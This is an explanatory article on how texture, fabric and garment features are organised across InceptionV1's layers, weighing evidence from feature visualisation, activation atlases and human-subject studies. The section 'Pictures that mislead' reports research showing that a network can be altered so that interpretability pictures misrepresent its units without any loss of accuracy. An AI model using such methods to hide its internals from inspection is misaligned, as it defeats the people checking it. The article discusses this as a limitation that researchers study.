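# How texture and clothing-category features are organised across the layers of convolutional image classifiers

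## The network, the terms, and the claim about fabrics and clothing

A convolutional image classifier is a neural network that takes in a photograph and returns a score for each category on a fixed list. It consists of layers, each of which computes its output from the output of the layer before. The layers are usually described as detecting increasingly complex features, starting with edges, then textures, then parts of objects, then whole objects. Clothing is a good test of that description because a garment has an outline and parts, like any other object, but the cloth it is made of also has its own surface pattern.

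*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (Carter, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) presents maps of the internal states of one image classifier, InceptionV1, with similar states placed close together. According to the paper, the maps of early layers such as mixed4b show "things that have similar textures near each other, like fabrics", and those of later layers show specific types of clothing. This observation takes up two sentences and comes with no measurement. It fits a much larger account, in which a network picks up textures first and builds its object categories out of them. That account goes well beyond the observation, which is easy to overlook because the two fit together.

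### From photograph to class scores

*Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) describes InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, which a team at Google designed. The network won the 2014 ImageNet challenge, a contest in sorting photographs into 1,000 classes. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports the network's error as 6.7%, meaning that the right class was not among its five highest-scoring classes for about one test image in fifteen.

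The basic operation is convolution. A unit is a small set of weights that the network applies at every position in the image. At each position it multiplies the numbers in a small window of the previous layer's output by those weights, adds the products and a constant, and replaces any negative total with zero:

activation at (x, y) = max(0, b + Σ weight × input, summed over the window around (x, y))

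A unit uses the same weights at every position, so one that responds to a pale diagonal line on blue responds to it anywhere in the picture. The values of all of a layer's units at one position form the activation vector for that position. Pooling, which comes between some layers, keeps only the largest value in each 3 by 3 window and moves the window two steps at a time, halving the width and height of the grid of positions. Convolution and pooling both widen the receptive field, the part of the original image that can affect a unit at one position.

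The first layer, conv2d0, has 64 units, each with a window of 7 by 7 pixels in three colours. Andrearczyk and Whelan (2016) note in *Using Filter Banks in Convolutional Neural Networks for Texture Classification* that first layers extract mainly edges. In a photograph of a denim jacket, scaled to the 224 by 224 pixels that the network accepts, the edges in a patch of the chest beside a button would be the line of a seam or the border between copper button and blue cloth. Scaling has probably already removed the weave, because a whole jacket at this size keeps its stitching and faded areas but hardly its threads.

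At mixed3b, the photograph is represented as a 28 by 28 grid with 480 values at each position, and a unit can draw on a region up to 91 pixels wide, about two-fifths of the picture's width. Carter and colleagues describe this layer as representing textures and simple patterns, so a unit here could plausibly respond to something like stitched, faded blue. At mixed4b, the grid is 14 by 14, with 512 values at each position. These values are the patch's activation vector, and the claim about fabrics concerns which patches from other photographs have vectors close to it.

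The table lists all twelve layers in order. The grids and unit counts come from Szegedy and colleagues, and the receptive fields are calculated from their filter sizes and steps.

| Place | Layer | Grid of positions | Units | Widest receptive field, in pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | conv2d0 | 112 × 112 | 64 | 7 |
| 2 | conv2d1 | 56 × 56 | 64 | 11 |
| 3 | conv2d2 | 56 × 56 | 192 | 19 |
| 4 | mixed3a | 28 × 28 | 256 | 59 |
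| 5 | mixed3b | 28 × 28 | 480 | 91 |
| 6 | mixed4a | 14 × 14 | 512 | 171 |
| 7 | mixed4b | 14 × 14 | 512 | 235 |
| 8 | mixed4c | 14 × 14 | 512 | 299 |
| 9 | mixed4d | 14 × 14 | 528 | 363 |
| 10 | mixed4e | 14 × 14 | 832 | 427 |
| 11 | mixed5a | 7 × 7 | 832 | 587 |
| 12 | mixed5b | 7 × 7 | 1,024 | 715 |

Szegedy and colleagues count 22 layers because they include two successive convolutions in each of the nine "mixed" layers, as well as the final scoring step. A mixed layer applies 1 by 1, 3 by 3 and 5 by 5 windows in parallel with a pooling branch and joins the results, so a single activation vector combines information from small and large regions.

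Mixed4b is the seventh of twelve layers, so it is a stretch to call it early, as the remark about fabrics does. Elsewhere in the same article, Carter and colleagues place the next layer, mixed4c, in the middle of the network. They also report that by mixed4b, animals and people have separated on the map and some fruit and other food has begun to appear. Whatever the layer does with fabrics, it also does a good deal of sorting by object.

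Small receptive fields could explain any grouping by fabric in mixed3a, where 59 pixels may cover only a swatch of cloth, but they would not explain the same grouping in mixed4b, where the widest receptive field is larger than the image. The outermost pixels probably have little effect in practice, because they reach a unit only through an unbroken chain of the widest filters, but information about a collar or a sleeve is still available to mixed4b.

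After mixed5b the network averages each of the 1,024 units over the 49 remaining positions and takes a weighted sum for each class. Write h for the activation vector at a position, and w and b for the weights and constant that belong to class c:

score for c = b + (1/49) × Σ w · h, summed over the 49 positions

A last step, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities. The formula has no further stage that could combine features into something new, so any combination that matters for telling a cardigan from a sweatshirt has to exist by mixed5b, in a form that a weighted sum can pick out. A network that scores well on garment classes must therefore have something like garment categories in its last layer, which makes that half of the 2019 observation close to inevitable. If either half is surprising, it is the one about fabrics.

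Two other networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, appear repeatedly in the evidence. AlexNet, which won the 2012 challenge, has five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected layers, in which every unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer. CaffeNet is a slightly altered version of AlexNet. ResNet-50, from 2015, has fifty layers and adds the input of each short block of layers to that block's output, which makes such a deep network easier to train.

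### Texture, material, fabric type and garment category

"Fabric" can mean several things, and the observation changes with the meaning. Computer vision has no agreed definition of texture, as Andrearczyk and Whelan concede, but researchers broadly accept that a textured region has repeated structure and local statistics that stay roughly the same from place to place. Knitted, striped and lacelike surfaces have texture in this sense. Material is what the surface consists of, such as wool or leather. In *Describing Textures in the Wild*, Cimpoi, Maji and colleagues (2014) use marble to show that neither texture nor material determines the other, since marble and leaves can both be veined and not all marble is veined. They collected 5,640 images under 47 texture words, many of which can describe fabrics, such as knitted, woven, lacelike, gauzy, frilly, pleated, paisley and polka-dotted.

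Fabric type and garment category are narrower. A fabric type is a kind of cloth, such as denim, lace or velvet, whatever someone makes out of it. A garment category is a kind of clothing, such as cardigan or kimono, whatever its cloth. Some examples pull the four apart:

| Thing in the photograph | Texture | Material | Fabric type | Garment category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wool cardigan | knitted | wool | wool knit | cardigan |
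| Cotton cardigan | knitted | cotton | cotton knit | cardigan |
| Sheep | curly, matted | wool | none | none |
| Knitted wool blanket | knitted | wool | wool knit | none |
| Velvet curtain | soft sheen, folds | silk, cotton or polyester | velvet | none |
| T-shirt with a printed knit pattern | knitted, to a camera | cotton | jersey | T-shirt |

If a layer placed the wool cardigan next to the sheep and far from the cotton cardigan, it would be sorting by material. That seems unlikely, since a wool cardigan and a sheep have few visible features in common. If the layer placed the two cardigans together, either texture or garment category could be responsible, because the cardigans share both. Comparing a cardigan with the blanket is more useful, because the blanket has the same texture but no sleeves. Including the printed T-shirt helps distinguish a response to the look of knitting from a response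 to knitwear itself.

The observation "Similar textures near each other, like fabrics" is ambiguous. It may mean that denim lies near denim and lace near lace, which ordinary visual similarity would produce. Or it may mean that denim and lace lie in one region of the map because both are cloth, even though they look very different, which would be more interesting. Two sentences of commentary are not enough to determine which pattern the maps contain.

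### What ImageNet's labels already teach

The network was trained on 1,281,167 labelled photographs, according to Andrearczyk and Whelan. ImageNet's official list of classes, *1000 synsets for Task 2 (same as in ILSVRC2012)*, includes "velvet" and "wool, woolen, woollen", as well as "jean, blue jean, denim", which covers both a garment and its cloth. These are the only three classes that name a fabric type or a cloth material outright, so there are none for lace, silk, leather or corduroy.

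Garment classes are far more numerous, roughly three dozen without counting hats, shoes and armour. They include cardigan, sweatshirt, jersey (which includes T-shirts), trench coat, fur coat, lab coat, suit, cloak, poncho, kimono, abaya, sarong, gown, academic gown, miniskirt, overskirt, pajama, apron, stole, sock and mitten, along with several kinds of swimwear and three of necktie. A separate class, also named Cardigan, is for the Welsh corgi breed. There is no jacket class, so a denim jacket has no label, and the nearest by name is jeans. Other classes are cloth objects that are not clothing: quilt, handkerchief, dishrag, bath towel, prayer rug, shower curtain and theater curtain. Andrearczyk and Whelan selected by eye 28 classes with a strongly textured appearance, including velvet, wool, dishrag and both curtains, as well as stone wall, honeycomb and head cabbage.

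This affects how much a cluster of fabrics can prove. Training adjusts every layer to improve the class scores, so having "velvet" as a class directly encourages the network to group images of velvet together. Szegedy and colleagues also attached auxiliary classifiers to intermediate layers during training to encourage discrimination there, which gives the middle layers a more direct training signal. Russakovsky and colleagues nonetheless list velvet among the hardest classes in the challenge. They call it a material, though strictly it is a fabric type, defined by its pile whatever the fibre. Texture in general seems to help classification. Taking the best entry from 2012 to 2014 and correcting for object size, they found 94.6% accuracy on classes with a little texture and 90.5% on classes with none.

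The labels also mix fabric with garment type. Cardigans are almost always knitted, fur coats are made of fur, and jeans are denim, so a network could recognise much of what defines these classes from texture alone. The challenge also allows each image exactly one correct label. A photograph of a wool cardigan could reasonably be labelled "wool" or "cardigan", and training lowers the score for whichever label the annotators did not choose. To some extent, this favours features that distinguish a ball of yarn from a finished garment. Because the two may have identical texture, they differ mostly in local shape, such as buttons, cuffs and collar edges.

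### Three claims

The neighbourhood claim is a precise version of the observation. In middle layers, activation vectors that lie close together share a fabric or texture, and in late layers they share a garment category. Testing this requires photographs of each garment in each fabric, such as a denim jacket, a denim skirt, a leather jacket and a leather skirt, labelled by both fabric and garment. One then measures which vectors lie nearest to the denim jacket's at each layer. If the claim is correct, the nearest should be the denim skirt's at mixed4b and the leather jacket's towards the end of the network. The distances must be measured in all of the layer's dimensions (512, for example), because a flat map discards most of them, and Carter and colleagues warn that the settings of the flattening step can change the result a great deal. The photographs must also be the same at every layer,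 or a difference between samples could be mistaken for a difference between layers.

The composition claim is that the network computes late garment features from earlier texture features together with other cues, such as local shape, and that the texture units in particular contribute substantially. Showing that mixed5b depends on mixed4b is not enough, because there is no other path from the image to the scores. The neighbourhood claim could hold even if the composition claim were false. The middle layer might group patches by cloth while the late cardigan feature drew on units for buttons and necklines and gave almost no weight to those for knitting. Maps cannot rule this out. Carter and colleagues show sand and water, which both support the class "sandbar", as separate regions in mixed4c and apparently fused into one in mixed5b. This suggests composition, but they also say that their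 maps lose the compositional structure of the activations. Evidence for composition has to come from the weights connecting texture units to garment units, and from interventions that test whether suppressing the texture units reduces the response to cardigans more than suppressing the same number of other units.

The abstraction claim, the strongest of the three, is that a cluster of fabrics is a general category the network has learned, and not only a group of images that look alike. Testing it requires images that look alike but belong to different categories, and images that look different but belong to the same one. A region for fabric would have to include smooth silk and cable knit but exclude a chain-link fence that resembles mesh and a honeycomb that resembles waffle weave. The network would have to represent the printed knit pattern differently from real knitting, at least when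 the photograph contains some clue to the difference. The region would also have to include lace and corduroy, which have no label of their own, since a tight cluster of velvet might exist only because the network was trained on a class called "velvet".

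## Pictures of what single units respond to

The idea that textures come first is based largely on feature visualisation, which generates an image that strongly activates one chosen unit. In 2017, three researchers published such images for every unit in InceptionV1's nine mixed layers. Viewed in layer order, the images roughly follow the familiar sequence. Google Research's *Feature Visualization* (2017), the blog post that announced the work, adds that the network uses each stage to detect the next. The images cannot establish this composition claim, because an image of what activates a unit does not show which earlier units produced the activation. They can indicate where in the network units for textures, objects and perhaps cloth are found, provided that they are a fair guide to how the units respond to photographs.

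### Making a picture

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, start from random noise and alter it in small steps. They first choose an objective, the quantity that the alterations should increase. It can be a unit's activation at one position, its activation over the whole grid, or the score for a class such as cardigan. Most of their pictures use the whole grid. For a unit z and an image I, the objective is then in effect an average:

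J(I) = (1/N) × Σ a(x, y), summed over the N positions of the layer

where a(x, y) is the activation of unit z at one position. Calculus gives the effect on J of a slight change in each pixel, and the program moves every pixel a little in the direction that raises J:

new I = I + η × ∂J/∂I

Here η sets the step size. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert took 2,560 steps with Adam, a standard procedure that adapts the step size as it goes.

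In this bare form, the method produces an image full of fine speckle that activates the unit strongly but resembles nothing in a photograph. The cause is not fully clear, but pooling and convolutions that skip positions seem to contribute, since they leave checkerboard patterns in the gradient ∂J/∂I. Keeping the image legible requires extra constraints, called regularisation. One can penalise fine detail, for instance by blurring the image at every step, or require that the image still activate the unit after small movements. One can also train a second model on real photographs and keep the image close to what that model produces.

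The program that made the 2017 pictures reduces speckle mainly by moving the image slightly at each step. It shifts the image by up to 16 pixels, rescales it by up to 5%, rotates it by up to 5 degrees and shifts it again by up to 8 pixels. It also adjusts coarse and fine waves that run across the whole image, rather than individual pixels, which seems to reduce the speckle further.

Stronger constraints make the picture more realistic, but they also make it harder to know which parts of it come from the network. *Feature Visualization* acknowledges that penalties on fine detail also suppress real edges. This is a problem for cloth, because a weave or a knit consists of fine, repeated detail.

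Because J is an average over all positions, the best image activates the unit everywhere at once. In mixed3a, which has a 28 by 28 grid, the unit's pattern has to fit 784 overlapping places. A unit for a small corner would yield a repeating pattern of corners, and a repeating pattern looks like texture whatever the unit detects. Schubert, who compiled the appendix to *Feature Visualization*, acknowledges there that the mixed3a pictures show a tiling. Some of the textured look of the early layers is therefore an artefact of the objective. He suggests that the single-position objective is often more informative from mixed4c onwards.

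A single picture is also only one extreme example. To get more variety, the authors generate several images together and reward them for differing. For each image they take every pair of units i and j in the layer and compute

G(i, j) = Σ a_i(x, y) × a_j(x, y), summed over all positions

and they then penalise similarity between one image's table of G values and another's. Finally, they compare the set with photographs from the dataset that activate the unit.

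Unit 143 of mixed4a illustrates why both steps matter. Its basic picture has eyes and downward curves, and seems to show the top of a dog's head. But some of the more varied images have no eyes and one has upward curves, which suggests that the unit responds mostly to the texture of fur. The photographs broadly confirm this, and one shows a spoon whose colour and texture resemble a dog's coat. The basic picture alone had made a texture unit look like a unit for part of an animal. A unit for ribbed knitting could similarly be mistaken for a cardigan unit if its picture included a button.

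### The catalogue from mixed3a to mixed5b

The appendix has a short comment on each layer and, for six of the nine layers, four captioned examples.

| Layer | Schubert's description | Captioned units |
|---|---|---|
| mixed3a | Textures, shown as a tiling | none |
| mixed3b | More complex textures, still very local | none |
| mixed4a | More complex patterns, some parts of objects | bookshelves; dog eyes; text and rivets; birds |
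| mixed4b | Parts of objects, with more of their surroundings | architecture; fluffy rope; trees; billiard balls |
| mixed4c | Objects and combinations, with many wheel detectors | palm trees; wheels; dogs on leashes; houses |
| mixed4d | Particular kinds of animal snout; the first units for unrelated things | dog snouts; primates; snake heads; restaurant dishes |
| mixed4e | Specific animals, complex textures, mixtures | turtle shells; ice cream and bread; cat fur; sombreros |
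| mixed5a | Often specific, but harder to read | candles; balls; brass instruments; traffic lights |
| mixed5b | Mostly "nonsensical collages" | none |

The table shows a trend from surfaces to objects, but texture detectors still appear in layers that detect objects. In mixed4e, Schubert finds detectors for complicated surfaces such as ice cream, bread and cauliflower. The turtle-shell unit in the same layer also responds to fretted instruments, presumably because shells and fretboards are both divided into plates or bars. As in mixed4b, a small receptive field cannot explain these responses to surfaces.

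Texture units therefore appear early and continue into later layers, where object units join them. This complicates the part of the neighbourhood claim about late layers. If mixed4e has many texture units, two garments could lie close together there partly because they are made of similar cloth. The catalogue does not establish how many texture units mixed4e has. Some apparent texture units may also be object units, since ImageNet has classes for ice cream, cauliflower and several kinds of bread, and a unit that helps to identify cauliflower would look much like a unit for its surface.

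Many units in the later layers also respond to more than one kind of object. Unit 55 of mixed4e, for example, responds to cats, foxes and the bodies of cars. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann et al., 2020) calls such units polysemantic, a term for which it cites *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata et al.). The sombrero unit, which also responds to satellite dishes, is a milder case, because both objects are broad, shallow discs and one visual feature could account for both responses.

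Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert concluded that single units may be the wrong pieces to study. Combinations of units can also produce sensible pictures. For example, adding a unit for black and white to one for mosaics gives a black-and-white mosaic. Even random combinations often seemed interpretable to them, though less often than single units did. Later work has studied combinations in different ways, including maps of averaged activations.

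Single-unit pictures help least in mixed5b, the layer where garment categories must be available. Schubert finds that the units there no longer seem to correspond to meaningful ideas, even though the layer has slightly more units than there are classes and so could have had a recognisable cardigan unit. The network presumably spreads the information about cardigans over many units, so a search for garment units could find almost none even in a network that recognises garments well.

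### Families in the first five layers

The 2017 catalogue leaves out the three layers before mixed3a and has no captioned examples for mixed3a or mixed3b. In 2020 members of the Circuits project, a collaboration that studies networks through individual units and their connections, sorted all 1,056 units in these first five layers into families. A family is a group of units that seem to detect the same kind of thing, often one feature in a dozen orientations or colours. The researchers assigned each unit to a family by looking at its generated picture, photographs that activate it, and its connections to the layers on either side.

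Texture units first become a major part of a layer in conv2d2, the third layer. They respond to hatching and to coarse or fine patterns, and a handful respond to one texture on one side and a different texture on the other. The same layer has tiny detectors for curves and corners, and about a quarter of its units detect lines. Mixed3a adds detectors for small circles and triangles, as well as precursors of fur detectors. By mixed3b, there are units for boundaries between objects, eyes, the parting of fur and small, crude heads. The newsletter Dynamically Typed reported over a dozen complex families of units in that layer.

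The survey weakens the simple account, in which textures are assembled into parts, more than the catalogue does. Texture and shape features develop together from the third layer on, and a head detector in the fifth layer would be surprising if early layers detected only textures. A garment feature could therefore draw on shape units from the start.

The researchers who grouped the units into families suspected that some families were real, but called many of the others categories of convenience or categories in which they had little confidence. They devoted whole articles to some units and only a few minutes to many others. Mixed3b in particular has units that seem to be on the way to detecting an animal's body part but also respond to much else. The survey is therefore good evidence that texture units exist in these layers, but weaker evidence about their exact share. The natural surface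 it examines most closely is fur, which the researchers attribute to the many dogs in ImageNet.

### Looking for cloth

The 24 captions in the 2017 appendix mention no cloth, and the only possible garment is a sombrero. The closest to cloth is the "fluffy rope" unit in mixed4b, which responds to twisted fibre. Carter and colleagues saw fabrics close together on their map of the same layer. Informal labels in example code for the method include "large fluffy" for another mixed4b unit, "small fluffy" for one in mixed4c and "shoulders" for one in mixed4e. The "shoulders" unit might respond to clothes, bodies or both.

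The 24 captions include few relevant examples, but they cover fewer than one in 200 of the roughly 5,500 units in the nine mixed layers. Schubert chose them to give an impression of each layer, not to represent clothing, so the absence of denim from the captions is no evidence that the network lacks a denim unit.

Public unit browsers allow a fuller search. OpenAI released Microscope, a website that shows every significant layer and unit in InceptionV1 and several other vision networks, so that anyone could check a claim about a particular unit. The announcement gives a car detector as an example and mentions no unit for cloth. Shin's interactive *Feature Visualization* applies the 2017 technique to more than 1,500 InceptionV1 units. Another browser, which opens at *conv2d0 · Channel 0*, shows each generated image beside the ten ImageNet photographs that most activate the unit, and crops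 the responsible region from each photograph. Its makers warn that these are "not definitive semantic labels".

The number of cloth units in InceptionV1 is still unknown. To count them, someone would have to set a rule for what qualifies and go through the browsers unit by unit. For a knitting unit, the photographs that activate it most strongly should include knitted blankets as well as cardigans. The crops would help, because a plain sleeve and a buttoned collar suggest different units even if both are cropped from the same photograph.

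### Do the pictures help people predict a unit?

If a picture captures what a unit responds to, someone who has seen it should be able to predict which photographs will activate the unit. Borowski and colleagues tested this on InceptionV1 with ten participants who knew convolutional networks, using 45 units from all nine mixed layers. In each trial, a participant saw nine images that strongly activate a unit and nine that activate it least, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

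Participants were right 82% of the time with generated images as the examples and 92% of the time with ordinary photographs. They were also faster and more confident with the photographs, which surprised the researchers, who had included them as a simple baseline. In a second experiment, with 23 participants and 80 units, participants were right 72% of the time with generated images and 91% with photographs when they saw the full set of examples. Experts did no better than lay people. Hand-picking the units for clarity made no significant difference, which is some reassurance about published examples.

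Participants had to judge photographs, which could be seen as giving the example photographs an unfair advantage. Borowski and colleagues reply that such methods are supposed to explain behaviour on natural images, which seems right. But the design has another weakness that matters for clothing. If a unit responds to knitting and its nine example photographs all show cardigans, a participant who concludes that it responds to cardigans will choose the cardigan in the next trial and score a point for a wrong explanation. Both query photographs also came from the extremes of the unit's range, which made the choice as easy as possible.

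The developers of the method had argued that generated images show what causes a unit's response better than photographs do, because optimisation separates the causes from what merely accompanies them. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested that argument. The researchers took a photograph that strongly activates an InceptionV1 unit and made two copies, each with a 90 by 90 pixel square covered. In one copy the square was where it reduced the activation most, and in the other where it reduced it least. The study asked 323 crowdworkers which copy activated the unit more, after showing them generated images, photographs, a mixture, partly blurred photographs or no examples.

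Participants were right 60% of the time with no examples, 67% with generated images, and 66% to 67% with the other kinds of example. Two of the authors took the test and did only slightly better than the crowdworkers. Always choosing the copy in which the main object is less covered, which requires no examples, would have scored 63%. The generated images therefore provide some causal information, but they have no detectable advantage over photographs.

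The test may be too harsh for texture units. The square covers about a sixth of the image, and a photograph of a cardigan shows knitting nearly everywhere, so a knitting unit's average activation would change by a similar amount wherever the square was placed. Participants would have little difference to detect. Zimmermann and colleagues found that accuracy tended to rise with the difference in activation between the two copies, and they list the square's fixed size and shape among the study's limits. They report results by layer and branch but not separately for texture units, so the reliability of these pictures for cloth is still unknown.

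*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) compared nine models in a similar experiment with human participants, and found that larger models and larger training sets did not make units easier to interpret. The most recent models appeared harder to interpret than older ones. Single-unit evidence from InceptionV1 may therefore be about as clear as such evidence gets, and it may not be possible to make the same catalogue for a network from 2023.

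### Pictures that mislead

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed in *Don't trust your eyes* that a network can be deliberately altered so that feature visualisation gives a misleading picture of what a unit responds to. They took an InceptionV1 unit that responds to feathers and another that responds to doughnuts, and added a small classifier that distinguishes photographs from generated images. This is easy because images optimised from noise never come to resemble photographs. A new unit then copies the feather unit when the input is a photograph and the doughnut unit when it is not. In normal use the new unit detects feathers, but feature visualisation produces a doughnut. Doing this to every unit in the last layer lowered the network's ImageNet accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

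Their second trick, which needs no classifier, relies on generated images usually activating units much more strongly than any photograph does. The researchers added components to a ResNet-50 layer that stay at zero until activations exceed the range that photographs produce. The images generated for all 512 units in the layer then looked nearly the same, and the network's accuracy did not change.

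Nobody tampered with the InceptionV1 of the 2017 catalogue, so the tricks alone do not discredit it. But the second trick works because generated images reach a range of activation that photographs do not, and this is also true of ordinary networks. Geirhos and colleagues therefore devised a check for unaltered networks. If a generated image of a cat explains a cat unit well, it should activate much the same units in earlier layers as real photographs of cats do. The check compares the two layer by layer, with the similarity between two real cat photographs as the best attainable result. They found that generated images largely activate different units from those that photographs activate. They also proved that the method can be guaranteed reliable only if one already knows a good deal about the network.

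The technique's developers had already conceded part of this. *Feature Visualization* warns that the technique will never give a completely satisfactory understanding by itself, and the Circuits researchers compared a unit's picture to a variable name in a program, a convenient label that leaves out much of the behaviour. Both groups also looked at photographs. This reasonably supports their conclusions about the fur unit, where the photographs included the telltale spoon, but it does little to justify inferring a fabric unit from a woven pattern in the catalogue. Geirhos and colleagues still consider the pictures useful for studying what a network represents. A picture can sensibly be used to suggest what a unit might respond to, provided the suggestion is then tested on photographs, which were the better guide in Borowski and colleagues' experiments.

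Some recent work on InceptionV1 analyses extracted features instead of single units. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (Bozoukov, 2025) uses sparse autoencoders to extract interpretable features from layers mixed4a to mixed4e. The catalogue's rope and cat fur entries both come from these layers, where polysemantic units become a serious obstacle.

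## Maps of activations, from fabrics to garments

The remark about fabrics and clothing comes from maps of combinations of units. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* compares units to letters and their common combinations to words, since you can learn far more about English from a list of words than from the alphabet. An activation atlas shows combinations that real photographs produce, with similar combinations placed close together.

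### How to draw an atlas

Carter and colleagues ran one million randomly chosen photographs from the ImageNet training set through InceptionV1. From each photograph they kept the activation vector at one random position, avoiding the edges, where the border distorts the values. This gave a million vectors per layer, though they found that 100,000 were often enough.

The UMAP algorithm then gives each vector a point on a flat map. It links each vector to a few of its nearest neighbours in the full space (15 by default in the standard software), and pulls linked points together on the map while pushing others apart. An older algorithm, t-SNE, works similarly. Both are designed to keep neighbours together, but not to keep distances to scale.

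Next, Carter and colleagues laid a grid over the map and averaged the vectors in each cell. For each average they generated an image, using the same kind of optimisation that produces pictures of single units, but with an objective that puts more weight on direction:

objective = (h · v)^(n+1) / (‖h‖ × ‖v‖)^n

Here v is the cell's average vector, and h is the activation vector that the image under construction produces at a position. The dot product h · v multiplies the two vectors unit by unit and adds the results. ‖h‖ and ‖v‖ are the vectors' lengths, and n sets how much direction matters. The expression equals h · v times the nth power of the cosine of the angle between the vectors.

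Suppose image A gives a dot product of 10 and a cosine of 0.5, while image B gives 8 and 0.9. With n = 0, image A scores 10 and image B scores 8. With n = 2, image B scores about 6.5 and image A only 2.5, because image A strongly activates the right units but also many wrong ones. Carter and colleagues also got better pictures by rescaling the activations so that no direction varied much more than the others, though they did not fully understand why this helped.

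Finally, each cell gets a class label. For an activation vector h and a class c, the calculation is:

attribution to c = h · ∇(score for c) = Σ h_i × ∂(score for c)/∂h_i, summed over the layer's units

The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, the list of derivatives on the right. Here h_i is the activation of unit i, and ∂(score for c)/∂h_i is the rate at which the score rises as that activation rises. A unit therefore contributes a lot only if it is active and the score is sensitive to its activation. Averaging the attributions over a cell shows which class the cell supports most.

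This calculation is exact in mixed5b because the score there is a weighted sum. The gradient is the class's weights divided by 49, and the attribution is the position's share of the score. In earlier layers the calculation is a linear approximation. Carter and colleagues report that early attributions are very small and the top classes fairly arbitrary, because a texture without its context does little to favour any class. The labels are therefore little help in finding fabrics in mixed4b, and someone has to look at a generated image and recognise cloth in it.

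### What the maps show

The pictures in mixed3b show textures and simple patterns. Those in mixed4c show things like eyes, leaves and water, which are useful for many classes, and those in mixed5b come close to the classes themselves. In mixed4a the map has one vague area for mammals, and by mixed4e it has divided into many narrow "peninsulas".

Carter and colleagues describe the mixed4c map in the most detail. One corner has animal heads, which look more like eyes, fur and noses than like separate species. Fur and backs appear below them, followed by feet on various kinds of ground, then bare ground, beaches and open water. The other side of the map has text, with people above it. Round fruit, arranged mostly by colour, lies between the people and the animals.

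The region of people includes clothing labels such as "bow tie" and "maillot" (a one-piece swimsuit), as well as "hammer", "flute" and "basketball". ImageNet has very few classes for people, but many of its photographs include them, so the network associates people with what they wear, hold and do. A cell can have a label without showing the object. Cells of open water have labels such as "starfish" and "stingray" with no animal in sight, and a cell labelled "bow tie" might show only a neck and shoulders.

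Mixed4c comes right after mixed4b, where Carter and colleagues noticed the fabrics, and it already has labels for clothing, grouped with the people who wear it. This grouping complicates the sequence from fabrics to clothing, because a close-up of tweed and a tweed jacket on a man could be far apart on the same map. If so, the fabrics in mixed4b might be mostly close-ups, curtains and bedding, and the apparent change between layers might partly reflect how people photograph cloth. The article does not give enough detail to rule this out.

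The maps also suggest how later features might combine earlier ones. For example, sand and water are separate in mixed4c but seem to join in mixed5b. For "fireboat", the mixed4d map has separate areas for windows, cranes and water, and the windows support "streetcar" even more strongly than "fireboat". A cardigan might similarly combine knitting, buttons and a neckline, with the knitting also supporting "sweatshirt" or "wool", but this is a guess because Carter and colleagues do not work through a garment.

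The article reports tests of some of the predictions that the maps suggested. On a map comparing grey whales with great white sharks, one picture on the shark side resembled the red stitching of a baseball. Pasting a baseball into a photograph of a grey whale changed the network's top class to great white shark. In tests of ten such patches on 1,000 training images of the class in question, the network switched to the intended class about two times in five. The atlas can therefore lead to correct predictions about the network's behaviour. However, the worked examples use a baseball, noodles and something resembling a steam locomotive, so they do not test the fabric region.

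The remark about fabrics and clothing has much less support, since it rests on a visual impression rather than a measurement. It appears in a passage inviting readers to browse the layers, though it comes from people who had looked at many of these maps.

The map also contains relatively little cloth. Its million photographs are spread over 1,000 classes, which gives about 1,000 patches per class. The "velvet" class would therefore supply about 1,000 patches, and the three dozen or so garment classes perhaps 36,000. Many of these must show a wall or a face instead. Clothes in photographs with other labels would add to the total, but nobody has estimated by how much.

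### Why mixed5b looks orderly

The map of mixed5b is orderly, although *Feature Visualization* shows meaningless collages for most of the layer's single units. The two findings are compatible if the layer represents garments by combinations of units.

In a hypothetical layer with only three units, cardigans activate units 1 and 2, socks activate units 1 and 3, and kimonos activate units 2 and 3. Every unit responds to two garments, so a picture of unit 1 might mix pieces of cardigan with pieces of sock. But the average vector for cardigans, (1, 1, 0), is unique to them, and its cosine with the vector for socks, (1, 0, 1), is only 0.5. An objective based on direction will therefore favour an image that activates units 1 and 2 but not unit 3, and this image should look like a cardigan.

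*Wider Networks Learn Better Features* (Gilboa and Gur-Ari, 2019) uses activation atlases to study how the number of units in a layer affects what it learns. In wide networks, Gilboa and Gur-Ari could interpret groups of units but not individual ones. This is consistent with mixed5b, which has more units than any other layer of InceptionV1, although width may not fully explain the pattern there.

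Averaging probably makes mixed5b look even tidier. If most of the vectors in a cell come from photographs of one class, averaging keeps what they have in common and largely cancels their differences. An orderly map is then good evidence that neighbouring vectors point in similar directions. But the pictures would look clean even if individual patches varied a good deal, because each picture shows an average of many patches.

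### What gets lost on a flat map

A cell's average is most reliable when the vectors in it are close together in the full space, which the atlas does not guarantee. UMAP may put a denim vector and a lace vector in the same cell because it cannot preserve every distance on a plane. Their average could then produce an image of a fabric that appears in neither photograph. Large cells can also hide a small group of fabrics by averaging it with its surroundings.

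Clustering in the full space would avoid this problem. The k-means algorithm, for example, divides the vectors into a chosen number of groups, each around its own average, or centroid. Carter and colleagues tried k-means and two other clustering methods, but found the resulting pictures "subjectively worse and less interpretable". They also preferred a map because readers can zoom in on it. These are good reasons for choosing a display, but they don't show whether the fabrics in mixed4b form a compact group in 512 dimensions. If they do, a clustering method should have a good chance of finding that group, and Carter and colleagues do not say in the article whether any did.

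The layout depends on the algorithm as well as its settings. For maps limited to one class, Carter and colleagues switched from UMAP to t-SNE because it generally gave better results. *ActUp* (2023) reports that most technical differences between the two algorithms have little effect on their maps. The exception is a normalisation step, and changing it makes t-SNE produce maps like UMAP's and vice versa. Without normalisation, t-SNE leaves much more space between clusters. The gaps around a peninsula in the atlas may therefore partly reflect the algorithm, and a wide gap between fabrics and people does not necessarily mean that the network separates them widely.

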